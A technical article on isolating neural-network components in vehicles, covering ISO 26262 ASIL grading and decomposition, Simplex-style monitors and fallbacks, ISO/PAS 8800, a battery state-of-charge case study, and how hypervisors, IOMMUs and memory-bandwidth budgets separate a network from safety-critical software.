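# Isolating a Learned Component Inside a Vehicle

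## What isolation means in a vehicle with a learned component

A learned component is a part of a vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nearly all of these components are neural networks. A network that finds lane markings, for instance, learns from many thousands of road images on which people have drawn the markings by hand. No engineer writes a rule for telling a white line from a strip of wet tar. These networks have made automated steering practical, but they also make mistakes that nobody can list in advance.

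Isolation is any measure that limits how the learned component can affect the rest of the vehicle, or how the rest can affect it. It keeps the damage from a mistake small by giving final control over steering and braking to the trusted side, the hardware and software that engineers have built and verified to a high standard. Only the trusted side has access to the actuators, which are the motors and valves that turn the road wheels and apply the brakes. Isolation does not make the learned component more accurate.

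### From the camera to the road wheels

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, each of which reads certain sensors and drives certain actuators. They exchange messages over shared wiring, most commonly a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. *AntibotV* (2024), a paper on detecting malicious software in vehicle networks, describes a common layout in which the powertrain and brakes use a high-speed CAN bus, telematics and body electronics use a slower one, and a gateway joins the two. Units on a bus take turns transmitting, and if two start at the same time, a priority value at the head of each message determines which one goes through.

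Cars are moving away from a separate control unit for every function. In the zonal architecture that *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes, one controller in each physical area of the car connects the nearby devices, and Ethernet running at gigabits per second links these controllers to a central high-performance computer. *Deterministic Task Scheduling in In-Vehicle Networks for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) mentions a further step, in which sensors and actuators bypass the zone controllers and connect directly to the central computer. The wiring between separate control units used to provide much of the isolation, but engineers have to design it in when a neural network and the braking logic share a chip.

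Lane centring illustrates how a command reaches the wheels. In 2018 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published an assessment of a generic lane-centring system, which keeps a car on a path within its lane. Cameras and other sensors detect the lane boundaries. A control module calculates a reference path, compares it with the car's position and heading, and converts the difference into a request for steering torque. The steering system arbitrates between this request, the driver's input and requests from functions such as stability control, then turns the front wheels.

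A learned component can sit almost anywhere along this path. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows a typical automated vehicle with eight vision components in its perception stage. The modules that merge their results, the planner and the controller may also be learned. In the most extreme case, a single end-to-end model maps sensor data to a planned path or to control commands. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* cites an early experiment in which such a network sent its output straight to a car's actuators, with only the actuators' own interfaces in between. A perception network's mistake passes through other code before it affects the wheels, but an end-to-end model's mistake does so only if someone adds code after the model.

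One example is a network that drives a car on a motorway by turning camera images into a steering torque and a target speed.

### Why nobody can verify the network like ordinary software

Engineers normally develop safety software by writing requirements, designing and coding to meet them, and then checking the result against them. The rigour required depends on the integrity level, a grade based on the harm a failure could do. General industry uses SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example for SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls for SIL 4. Cars use ASIL A to D, from the standard ISO 26262, based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. NHTSA rated the hazards of lane centring between ASIL B and ASIL D for systems that keep the driver engaged. For systems where the driver may have stopped paying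 attention, or need not watch the road at all, it rated every hazard ASIL D, the strictest grade.

The motorway network cannot reach that grade in the usual way because there is no requirements document to check it against. Its specification, as the National Academies put it, is its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible camera image, or of every combination of image and lidar scan, so the specification is always incomplete. Where examples are missing, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce a response between theirs. Some learning methods have great difficulty achieving this smoothness.

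The errors are also unevenly distributed. Training usually minimises average error, and the easiest way to do that is to perform well on common cases, even if accuracy on rare ones suffers. For the motorway network, dry asphalt with clean lines is the common case, and roadworks where old and new markings cross might be a rare one. A network can also score well by relying on irrelevant features. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

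Driving conditions can differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. The car may enter situations that the data barely covered, the data may have come from a simulator that differs from the road, or cases that were rare in training may become frequent. Roads are also an open world, so objects that no training set contained will appear even in the places and weather the designers intended. A detector for novel inputs helps, but it is also limited by its training. A network learns only the features its training task required, so the detector can miss an object that is new in some other respect.

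Mathematical proof is of little help for now, because existing methods certify a network only against narrow classes of disturbance, such as changes to the pixels below a fixed total size, and do not scale to large networks. That leaves testing. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by driving alone that the motorway-driving network causes fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Bringing that chance below 5 per cent at λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand cars running day and night would need some 340 years, and the manufacturer would have to start the test again after retraining the network.

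The National Academies compare the same error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems, with the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier. The comparison is loose because benchmark errors are measured per image and safety targets usually per hour of operation, and because the classifier dates from 2019. But even with a third as many errors, the classifier's error rate would be ten million times the baseline. Their report calls for research into components with verified accuracy across their whole operating range. Until such components exist, it leaves engineers to build a system that meets the target even though the component in it does not. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that neural networks are untrustworthy by definition and that the architecture has to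 contain them.

### Two kinds of harm

A learned component can do harm in two quite different ways, and a defence against one may be useless against the other.

A learned component may disturb other software in the vehicle. A stray write from the network's software can corrupt the braking function's memory. A long computation can use up the processor time that the steering loop needed, and a stuck process that keeps sending high-priority messages can block other messages on a CAN bus. AUTOSAR (2024), the partnership that standardises much of the industry's software, follows ISO 26262 in sorting such faults into four groups: memory, timing, execution and the exchange of information. Neural networks raise the risk of these faults. As Nesti and colleagues explain, they typically run on large general-purpose frameworks under an operating system such as Linux, with many third-party libraries that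 were not written to safety rules and that give attackers many possible targets. The graphics processors that speed up the networks are fast on average, but the time they take for any single computation can vary unpredictably.

Freedom from interference rules out this first harm. It means that a fault in one element cannot make a more critical element fail. When software of different grades shares a computer, ISO 26262 lets the developer either build all of it to the highest grade present or ensure that the lower-graded parts cannot interfere with the higher-graded ones. The developer cannot take the first option if the software includes a neural network, for the reasons above. The main way to prevent interference is partitioning, which gives each part its own region of memory and a protected share of processor time.

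The other harm is a well-formed command that is wrong. Suppose the motorway network mistakes an old, half-erased line for the lane edge and requests a gentle torque to the right. The message arrives on time with the correct format, a valid checksum and a plausible value, and the network has not touched any other component's memory. Even a perfect partition will deliver this command to the steering system as it would a correct one.

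A small heading error can take a car out of its lane before the driver corrects it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car whose heading is off by one degree drifts sideways at about 0.52 metres per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side and crosses the line after about 1.6 seconds. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) cites one study in which a disengaged driver took roughly 0.7 seconds to steer after an audible or vibrating warning, and others in which the driver's attention took about ten seconds to return to the road. Both figures are measured from a warning, and a network that is wrong with high confidence doesn't give one.

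The standards make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. The standards do not match the two harms exactly, since a hardware fault can also produce a wrong command. Still, NHTSA explicitly leaves perception failures out of its lane-centring assessment. A complete case for freedom from interference does not show whether the network has found the right line.

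### Four measures on the motorway

Four measures follow from this, and a vehicle normally needs all of them.

The first step is to separate the computation by giving the motorway network its own processor, or its own partition of a shared one. Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor, software that splits one computer into isolated virtual machines, to separate the network from sensing, actuation and safety monitoring. If the network crashes or stalls, the trusted side detects the missing message and keeps running.

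The next measure is to restrict the network's inputs. To steer and set speed on a motorway, the network needs camera images, the car's speed and perhaps its yaw rate. It does not need data from the passengers' phones or the diagnostic port, and a faulty or hijacked unit cannot influence the network through a signal it does not receive. The network still needs the camera, however, and Nesti and colleagues note that printed patches or specially shaped objects placed in the scene can make a network produce a wrong output.

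The third measure limits the component's commands, whatever the reason behind them. Authority is how much, how fast and for how long a component can move an actuator. NHTSA gives the example of a lane-centring system limited to 3 newton-metres of steering torque in either direction, which the driver can still overpower by hand. The system may then be unable to follow tighter bends. The rate of change can be limited too. At 3 newton-metres per second, a swing from full left to full right torque takes two seconds. The trusted side would cap the target speed and the acceleration in the same way, and the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot enforces limits of this general type. Limits are practical at the command end of the path because a torque is a single number, which is easy to check against a range. Serban observes that range checks are impractical for the output of an object recogniser,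 whose possible answers are roughly all the objects in the world.

But a fixed limit does not account for where the lane is, and the one-degree drift needs very little torque. So the fourth measure is to check the commands against the vehicle's situation and override them when necessary. This requires a monitor, a simpler element that observes the learned component or the state of the vehicle during operation, and a fallback, the simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over.

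The standard arrangement of these parts is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a capable but unverified controller and a simple, verified one. The unverified controller is in charge by default, and according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) it may be a neural network, complex software or even a human pilot. Following the rule set out by Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor lets a command through if the state it leads to is still within the stability margin, and rejects it if it might lead outside. The monitor does not judge whether the command is the best one, or even a correct one. After a rejection the simple controller takes over, and the monitor can switch back once the system is safe and stable again.

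The idea is older than deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, devised it to let factories and defence systems install new control software without stopping and survive the bugs in it. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the second can handle.

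On the motorway, the fallback might be a simple lane-holding controller that also slows the car. Suppose it needs one second to reduce the sideways drift of 0.52 metres per second to zero at a constant rate. The car drifts another 0.26 metres in that time, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the car is still more than 0.26 metres from the line, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay. A threshold of 0.6 metres would be more cautious, but the monitor would then also switch whenever the car drifted harmlessly a little off centre under the network's control. Overriding the learned component when its action would have been safe is called an unnecessary intervention, and drivers who experience many of these may well switch the system off.

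If the monitor gets its lane position from the same camera as the learned component, using a similar network, low sun can cause errors in both at once. This is a common cause, a single fault or condition that defeats both the learned component and the element meant to check it. Duplicating parts does not remove it. Sha and colleagues argued in 1995 that replicating ordinary software does not protect against design errors, because every copy contains them. The monitor needs a different basis for its judgement, and it needs the first measure too. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part and that the simple part always runs on time. Without that separation, the failure that makes an override necessary could also disable the override.

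## Deciding what to contain and where to draw the boundary

Before isolating the motorway network, an engineer has to decide what counts as part of it and how much harm each of its mistakes could do. ISO 26262 provides a procedure for this, and its 2018 edition is still the baseline for production cars, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). The engineer lists everything the component can affect, works out what happens if each output is wrong, late, missing or stuck, and grades the harm. After that, the engineer chooses which parts of the vehicle must meet the resulting safety requirements.

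### Listing the effects and the ways they can go wrong

NHTSA starts its hazard analysis of electric-vehicle batteries by stating which components and interactions are inside the system and how the system interacts with everything outside it. The motorway network's obvious outputs are a steering torque and a target speed, but the list should also include the message telling the driver that the system is available, the network's other traffic on the bus, and the memory and processor time it shares. There can be many such side effects. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, found 1,005 possible causes of unsafe commands in a generic lane-centring system, 289 of which were hazardous interactions with other components in the vehicle.

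To find the failures, Becker and colleagues took 24 functions of the system and applied seven guidewords to each: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. This produced 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to at least one of five hazards: too little steering, too much steering, unexpected loss of the system, a confused handover with the driver, and interference with other systems such as stability control. None of the guidewords covers lateness. A second method, systems-theoretic process analysis, covered it by checking whether each command could start too soon or too late, or last too long or too short.

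The consequences depend on the road. At 30 metres per second, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 0.9 metres per second squared to follow a left-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. If the steering torque disappears and the wheels straighten, the car drifts ½ × 0.9 × t² metres from the lane centre in t seconds, so it covers its 0.85 metres of spare room in about 1.4 seconds. The other failures have the following effects if the wheels respond at once and nobody intervenes.

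| Torque output | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The torque drops to zero in the bend | The car reaches the line after 1.4 s |
| Stuck | The torque for the bend continues after the road straightens | The car reaches the line after 1.4 s |
| Wrong | The network steers right instead of left, equally hard | The car reaches the line after 1.0 s |
| Late | The torque arrives 0.2 s after the bend begins | The car is 2 cm off its path and drifting at 0.18 m/s, which later commands can correct |

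### Grading the harm

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures the share of operating time the vehicle spends in situations where the failure would be dangerous. NHTSA gives the bands as under 1 per cent for E2, 1 to 10 per cent for E3 and over 10 per cent for E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how many drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. C0 means the event is controllable in general, C1 means at least 99 per cent could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90 per cent could, and C3 means fewer than 90 per cent could.

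The sum of the three ratings determines the integrity level. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) assigns ASIL D to a sum of 10, C to 9, B to 8 and A to 7. A lower sum, or a zero for any rating, gets no ASIL and is marked QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good engineering is enough.

For the motorway network, leaving the lane at speed could kill someone (S3), and the car spends far more than a tenth of its time on motorways (E4). If nearly all drivers would catch the error (C1), the three numbers add up to 8 and the grade is ASIL B. If the driver is looking at a phone (C3), the same error is graded ASIL D. Exposure measures time on the motorway, not how often the network fails, so a manufacturer cannot lower the grade by showing that the network is usually right.

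The worst situation sets the grade for each hazard. Becker and colleagues rated too little steering as ASIL B with an attentive driver, but too much steering as ASIL D at every level of automation. They assumed no limit on the torque and left out all safety measures until they had finished grading. A torque limit added later therefore does not lower the ASIL D grade, and is itself one of the parts that must meet it.

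### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as preventing excessive steering from taking the car out of its lane. The requirements derived from that goal inherit its ASIL, as does the software that implements them. Without further measures, the motorway network would inherit ASIL D, and nobody can show that it meets that level. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies only one way to lower a learned component's ASIL after the hazard analysis, which is ASIL decomposition.

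Decomposition divides a requirement between two elements, each of which could satisfy it alone. No Magic, an engineering software company, lists the permitted splits in its documentation. ASIL D can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM, and ASIL C can become B plus A or C plus QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original grade. The useful split for the motorway network is D plus QM, which assigns the whole ASIL D requirement to the monitor and fallback and leaves the network at QM.

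If the monitor is rated below the hazard, the network must meet the rest of the safety requirement. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing a learned component responsible for an ASIL D function with a verified safe-state mechanism and a simpler monitor, verified to ASIL B for example. Under the permitted splits, the network must then meet ASIL B as well. The safe-state mechanism cannot meet that requirement in the network's place, because it acts only when the monitor triggers it. The proposal works for an ASIL B hazard, but an ASIL D hazard needs either an ASIL D monitor or a network that can be certified to ASIL B.

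The split is also invalid unless the two elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both keep the original grade, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. For example, suppose the network requests a dangerous torque once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such request in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated to the network's errors, a dangerous torque gets through once in ten million hours. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the network's errors happen in low sun, which also blinds the monitor. Those errors alone get through once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Making the monitor more accurate in good light would hardly change the overall rate.

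exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms* explains that freedom from interference covers only failures that cascade from one element into a more highly graded one. Independence also requires that the two elements share no cause of failure, such as a camera they both rely on. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise says that engineers should count perception channels as redundant only if they share no failure modes, including identical functional deficiencies; otherwise, they should include the dependence in the statistics.

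A second neural network used as the check rarely meets this condition. Schildbach points to evidence that independent teams writing the same software tend to make the same errors. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* calls for at least three learned components, with different models, training data and development teams, and warns that each may still need safety measures at the original grade. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites work in which the vehicle checks, while running, that redundant subsystems are independent and diverse. That could help when suppliers add or replace parts, but someone still has to know which shared weaknesses to look for.

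Decomposition does not relax the targets for random hardware faults either. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, explains that the method is meant for systematic failures, such as design errors, and that companies have often applied it in other ways. The ASIL D target, which Schildbach gives as at most 10 hardware failures in 10⁹ hours, still applies after a split.

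### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that a learned component rated QM can still need further examination. In their example, a perception component decides whether the car is on a motorway, where the driver may let go of the wheel. On a similar road nearby, it wrongly offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. They rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6 and so gives QM. But ISO 21448, the standard on intended functionality, leaves exposure out of this first check and calls for an assessment of the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

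ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, sets out how to do that work for a learned component. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the rules on splitting and independence still apply. Developers have to write safety requirements for the learned component, link each one to requirements on the training data, analyse both the data and the model for safety faults, monitor the component in use, and approve it again after every change. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also lists defining boundaries and interfaces among the steps.

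Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of such requirements. Their motorway detector must classify at least 99 per cent of cases correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. Their example of an overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so a detector that just meets its own limit could make 1,000 false classifications in a million kilometres. To meet the overall target, the driver and the rest of the car would have to prevent 999 of them from leading to an undesired event.

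ISO/PAS 8800 helps least with that last calculation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks away. The engineer therefore has to complete the hazard analysis and this breakdown first, then use ISO/PAS 8800 for whatever remains with the network.

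### A worked case: estimating a battery's charge

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a learned component that estimates an electric car's state of charge, the percentage of battery capacity that remains. Conventional software estimates this by counting the charge flowing in and out, reading the battery's voltage at rest, or using a physical model. The learned component is a recurrent neural network that uses 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature for each estimate. Skoglund told Euronews (2025) that AI components used to be barred from vehicles because causality and liability are hard to prove with a black box.

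If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. Overcharging generates heat, breaks down the electrolyte and in extreme cases leads to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself until it burns. The worst outcome that Skoglund and colleagues consider is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment. If the estimate is too high, the battery may discharge too deeply or run out on the road.

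The study's design adds a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before thermal runaway. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800, so the boundary between them also separates the two standards. The study assigns no ASILs to the hazards, but *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) gives typical ratings of D for fire and toxic gas, C for overcharging, and B for discharging too far. Under those ratings, if the monitor caught every dangerous estimate, it would have to meet ASIL D for fire and gas, and the network could be QM.

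Skoglund and colleagues state that the monitor must be able to intervene in all of the complex component's failure modes, or else the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their analysis shows that this condition is not met. They took ISO 26262's standard measures against sensor failures and assigned each to the monitor or to the learned estimator. Three measures stayed with the estimator: detecting stuck or oscillating signals during operation, detecting offsets and stuck values with test patterns, and responding correctly to out-of-range sensor inputs.

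How much this matters depends on the hazard. During overcharging, the cells' voltage and temperature rise whatever the network estimates, so a monitor with its own sensors can stop the charging. Suppose instead that the battery is 20 per cent full and the network estimates 50 per cent. A lithium cell's voltage changes fairly little over the middle of its range, and the temperature is normal, so neither value crosses a limit. The monitor can still prevent damage by cutting off the discharge at a minimum voltage, but by then the driver may be in the fast lane, relying on charge that the battery does not have. Blocking the estimate will not restore that charge. If an engineer assigns an ASIL to that loss of power, the network must meet the resulting safety requirement unless a second, independent estimate can meet it instead.

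To test the network with faulty inputs, the researchers forced one bit of one input to 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the estimates with the originals. They tested both values for 62 bits in each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 cases. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs but affected the estimates least, so the size of an input fault did not reliably predict the error it caused. The effect also varied with the charge level, and one voltage fault had a significant influence only below 44 per cent charge.

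A range check would easily catch some of these faults, because the software scales every input to between 0 and 1. Forcing the eleventh bit to 1 turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, which the check would reject. But forcing the tenth bit to 0 turns 0.8 into 0.05, which would pass. Voltage, the input whose faults did the most damage, is also one of the two inputs the monitor relies on. If both elements read the same voltage sensor, its failure is a common cause and the split is invalid.

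The experiments are evidence that the network needs protection from bad inputs, but the researchers did not test whether this monitor provides it, which they leave for future work. They used data from only one type of cell, discharging at 25 °C, although the most serious hazard arises during charging.

### Advice, bounded control or full driving

How much an engineer has to contain depends on the network's place in the system. A network that only gives advice, for example by showing a warning when the car drifts towards a line, has no access to the actuators, and the driver can ignore it. Many such functions will be QM, but each one needs checking. For example, the motorway detector in hands-off driving doesn't move an actuator either, but a mistake is dangerous because the driver acts on it. If other software acts on the network's output automatically, the network is part of the control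 path, even if its designers call it something else.

With bounded control, the network steers within limits and an attentive driver supervises. A torque limit of 3 newton-metres, enforced by the trusted side, addresses the ASIL D hazard of too much steering, provided that drivers can overpower that torque in time. The limit doesn't address too little steering, because it can't add missing torque. That hazard is ASIL B while the driver is attentive, and it requires a monitor to detect the missing torque and a warning or fallback to respond to it.

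In full driving, nobody is available to correct a mistake, so every lane-centring hazard is ASIL D, except the handover hazard in cars with no driver to hand over to. Switching off is also no longer safe. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 was designed mainly for functions that can shut down after a fault, while an automated vehicle has to keep operating. The fallback has to steer and brake without the network, so it needs its own view of the road, its own power and a working path to the actuators, all at ASIL D. The trusted side then grows from a small checker into a second, simpler driving system. For a first product, bounded control is usually the better choice, because most of the ASIL D work goes into a limiter that engineers can verify completely.

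### Where to cut an end-to-end model

In a conventional design, the engineer can also draw boundaries inside the driving software. One module outputs the positions of the lane lines in metres, another the car's position between them, and another the torque. Each value has a meaning, so the engineer can write a requirement for it and compare it with another source.

The internal values of an end-to-end model have no assigned meaning or intended value, so engineers cannot apply a guideword such as "less than intended" to them. The lane-centring analysis found 34 separate malfunctions in detecting the left and right markings, finding the lane width, locating the car in the lane and calculating the torque. An end-to-end model does all of this inside the network, so engineers can examine only the failures of its final output. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended that the standard allow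 machine learning only at the level of individual components, because end-to-end use rules out most techniques for system safety. That argument still holds for the inside of the model, but a manufacturer that wants to use an end-to-end model can place boundaries around it.

The trusted side can check at the sensor input that images and speed readings are recent, within range and consistent with one another. These checks would catch a frozen camera, but not the network mistaking the half-erased line for the lane edge, since the image itself is correct.

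If the model outputs a planned path, that is the most useful place for the boundary. A path has a physical meaning and extends into the future. In the earlier example of a one-degree heading error, a three-second path would end 1.57 metres to the side, well over the line, so a monitor that knows where the lane is could detect the crossing 1.6 seconds before it happens. A verified controller on the trusted side then converts an accepted path into torque. The monitor needs its own source for the lane position. Some end-to-end models also output the lane lines they detect, but the path may not depend on those lines, and an error in the network can corrupt both.

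If the model outputs torque and target speed directly, the only place to put a boundary after the network is at the actuator command. There, the trusted side can limit each value and its rate of change, and it can predict the car's motion over the next moment from its current speed and heading. It cannot check where the car is planned to be in three seconds, because the network doesn't output that. An engineer who can influence the model's design should therefore ask for a path as the output. The limits on the actuator command should stay as well, because a fault in the controller or the wiring can still corrupt a command after the path has passed its check.

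## Separating computation, memory and timing

The motorway network's safety requirement can be split into ASIL D for the monitor and fallback and QM for the network only if the network's software cannot corrupt the monitor's memory or make the monitor run late. How hard this is depends on how much hardware the network and monitor share.

### Separate hardware or a divided chip

Two separate computers share no memory and no processor time, so the engineer has to examine only the link between them, the power supply and any shared sensors. Nesti and colleagues cite several research systems that use this approach, but point out that duplicating hardware is a problem in vehicles with tight limits on size, weight and power consumption.

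A cheaper choice is a separate microcontroller, a small computer with its processor, memory and connections on one chip. Its timing is much easier to predict than a large processor's. It can run a torque limiter, a monitor and a simple fallback, and hold the only connection to the steering, but it is too slow to run a second perception system. NVIDIA's (2026) product brief for its IGX Thor robotics computer shows a safety microcontroller next to the main chip. The main chip also has a "safety island" with its own operating system, separate from the processors and GPU that run Linux.

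The remaining choice is to put everything on one chip and divide it with a hypervisor, which can run a different operating system on each side. Safety designs usually run the hypervisor directly on the hardware, which keeps its code small. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues propose a design in which only the hypervisor and the safety-critical domain need certification. The Linux domain may crash or be taken over by an attacker. Only the critical domain can access the actuators, while the Linux domain controls the GPU because GPU drivers are often available only for Linux. The fallback therefore has to work without the GPU, and the hypervisor has to meet the same safety grade as the monitor, because an error in it could remove the separation.

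### Cores, memory and devices

A hypervisor for safety-critical systems usually divides the chip once, at start-up. Each operating system gets certain processor cores, a range of memory and certain devices. An endless loop in the network's software then occupies only the network's cores, and the hardware stops those cores from writing outside their memory range. If the network and the monitor have to share a core, the hypervisor can give each a fixed time slot, but a monitor with a slot of 2 milliseconds in every 10 may have to wait 8 milliseconds to run. A car at 30 metres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time.

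Network cards, camera interfaces and GPUs also write to memory, without going through the processor cores or the checks that apply to them. A faulty Linux driver could therefore instruct a device to overwrite the monitor's data. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) protects against this by translating every address a device uses and blocking those outside the memory of the device's owner.

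The IOMMU can also cause delays. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, examined an IOMMU on a chip from the same family that Nesti and colleagues used. This IOMMU stores 64 recent translations for each group of devices. A busy device can displace another device's translations, and the other device's next transfer then has to wait for a new lookup. Transfers took up to 1.79 times as long, and small ones slowed down most because the lookup made up more of their total time. A monitor's sensor readings are often small transfers, so the engineer should connect its sensors through a different group from the network's devices if the chip's layout allows it.

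### Caches and memory bandwidth

Dividing the memory determines which domain may use each part, but not how long an access takes. As *SP-IMPact* (2025) explains, the domains still compete for the last-level cache, main memory and the system bus. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When a neural network reads millions of weights through a shared cache, it pushes out the monitor's data, which the monitor then has to fetch again from slower main memory.

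Reserving part of the cache for each side prevents this displacement, but it does not always prevent the slowdown. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, ran an image-tracking program next to a program designed to cause as much interference as possible. On one of their boards, when the interfering program read heavily, the tracker took 1.28 times as long, and reserving half the cache for the tracker cut this to 1.08. When the interfering program wrote heavily, the tracker took 1.59 times as long with no reservation, 1.63 times with half the cache and 2.8 times with a quarter. A program with a smaller share of the cache has to use main memory more often, and both programs still share the memory controller. On NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for robots and vehicles, the researchers saw interference even between programs on separate clusters of cores, because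 the clusters share another cache.

Access to main memory needs its own limit. In *H-MBR*, Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) gave a critical Linux system one core and let a second system write to memory continuously from the other three. Although the two systems also had separate memory ranges, one image-processing task on the critical system took up to 2.3 times as long. If a monitor normally needs 5 milliseconds of computation every 10 milliseconds, the same slowdown would stretch that to 11.5 milliseconds, and the monitor would miss every deadline.

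Their remedy is for the hypervisor to give each core a budget of memory accesses per period. A hardware counter on each core tracks its accesses, and when the core has used up its budget, the hypervisor stops it until a timer starts the next period. With a budget of 50 accesses every 10 microseconds for the neighbour, the critical tasks ran almost as fast as they did alone. With a budget of 100, the most sensitive task still took 1.45 times as long. The timer's overhead on the neighbour was 14.3 per cent with a period of 1 microsecond, but less than 1 per cent with a period of 10 microseconds.

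The main drawback is that the neighbour loses bandwidth. A budget of fifty accesses every 10 microseconds allows 5 million a second. If each access moves a full 64-byte cache line, that is 320 megabytes a second, so a network with 10 megabytes of weights would need about 31 milliseconds just to read them once. A network with 1 gigabyte would need more than three seconds. A budget strict enough to protect the monitor may therefore make a large network too slow for driving.

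### Graphics processors

Budgets of this kind limit the processor cores, but a large network usually runs on a GPU, which can issue thousands of memory requests at once. Oliveira and colleagues leave GPUs for future work. *ROSGuard* (2025), which regulates robot software on the Jetson AGX Orin, likewise estimates bandwidth from events at the cores' caches.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured the result on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose processor cores and GPU share one memory. Typical robot tasks on the cores, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model ran on the GPU. The same test caused no slowdown on a server whose GPU has its own memory. Zhang and Ma expect the problem on other shared-memory devices, and they list Jetson Thor, a chip for robots, as having the same memory bandwidth as the DGX Spark.

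The obvious countermeasures did little. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 computing units barely helped the robot tasks. The DGX Spark has no counters that show how much bandwidth the models and the robot tasks each use, and no direct way to limit it. Pausing the models whenever a robot task was running also failed, because a model could stop only after finishing its current pass through the network. A pass took about 70 milliseconds for one word fragment from the language model and 285 milliseconds for one image in a vision-language model, while the robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds. With pausing, the worst-affected task missed 84.8 per cent of its deadlines.

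Zhang and Ma's own scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass into groups of layers and calculates how much memory traffic each group causes. It then calculates how much traffic each waiting task can tolerate without missing its deadline. Suppose a task has a deadline of 60 milliseconds, takes 40 milliseconds alone and slows by 5 milliseconds for each gigabyte the GPU moves. It can tolerate (60 − 40) / 5 = 4 gigabytes. A mid-sized language model moves about 15 gigabytes to produce one word fragment, so Ripple would let roughly a quarter of that pass run before the task finishes.

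In tests of Ripple, every robot task missed fewer than 2 per cent of its deadlines. That is a good result for a household robot, but for a safety monitor running ten times a second, a 2 per cent miss rate would mean one miss every five seconds. Ripple also requires changes to the software that runs the models, so that it stops when its allowance is used up. Software that is faulty or controlled by an attacker can ignore that limit. Ripple is therefore an efficient way to share a chip, but the trusted side should not depend on it.

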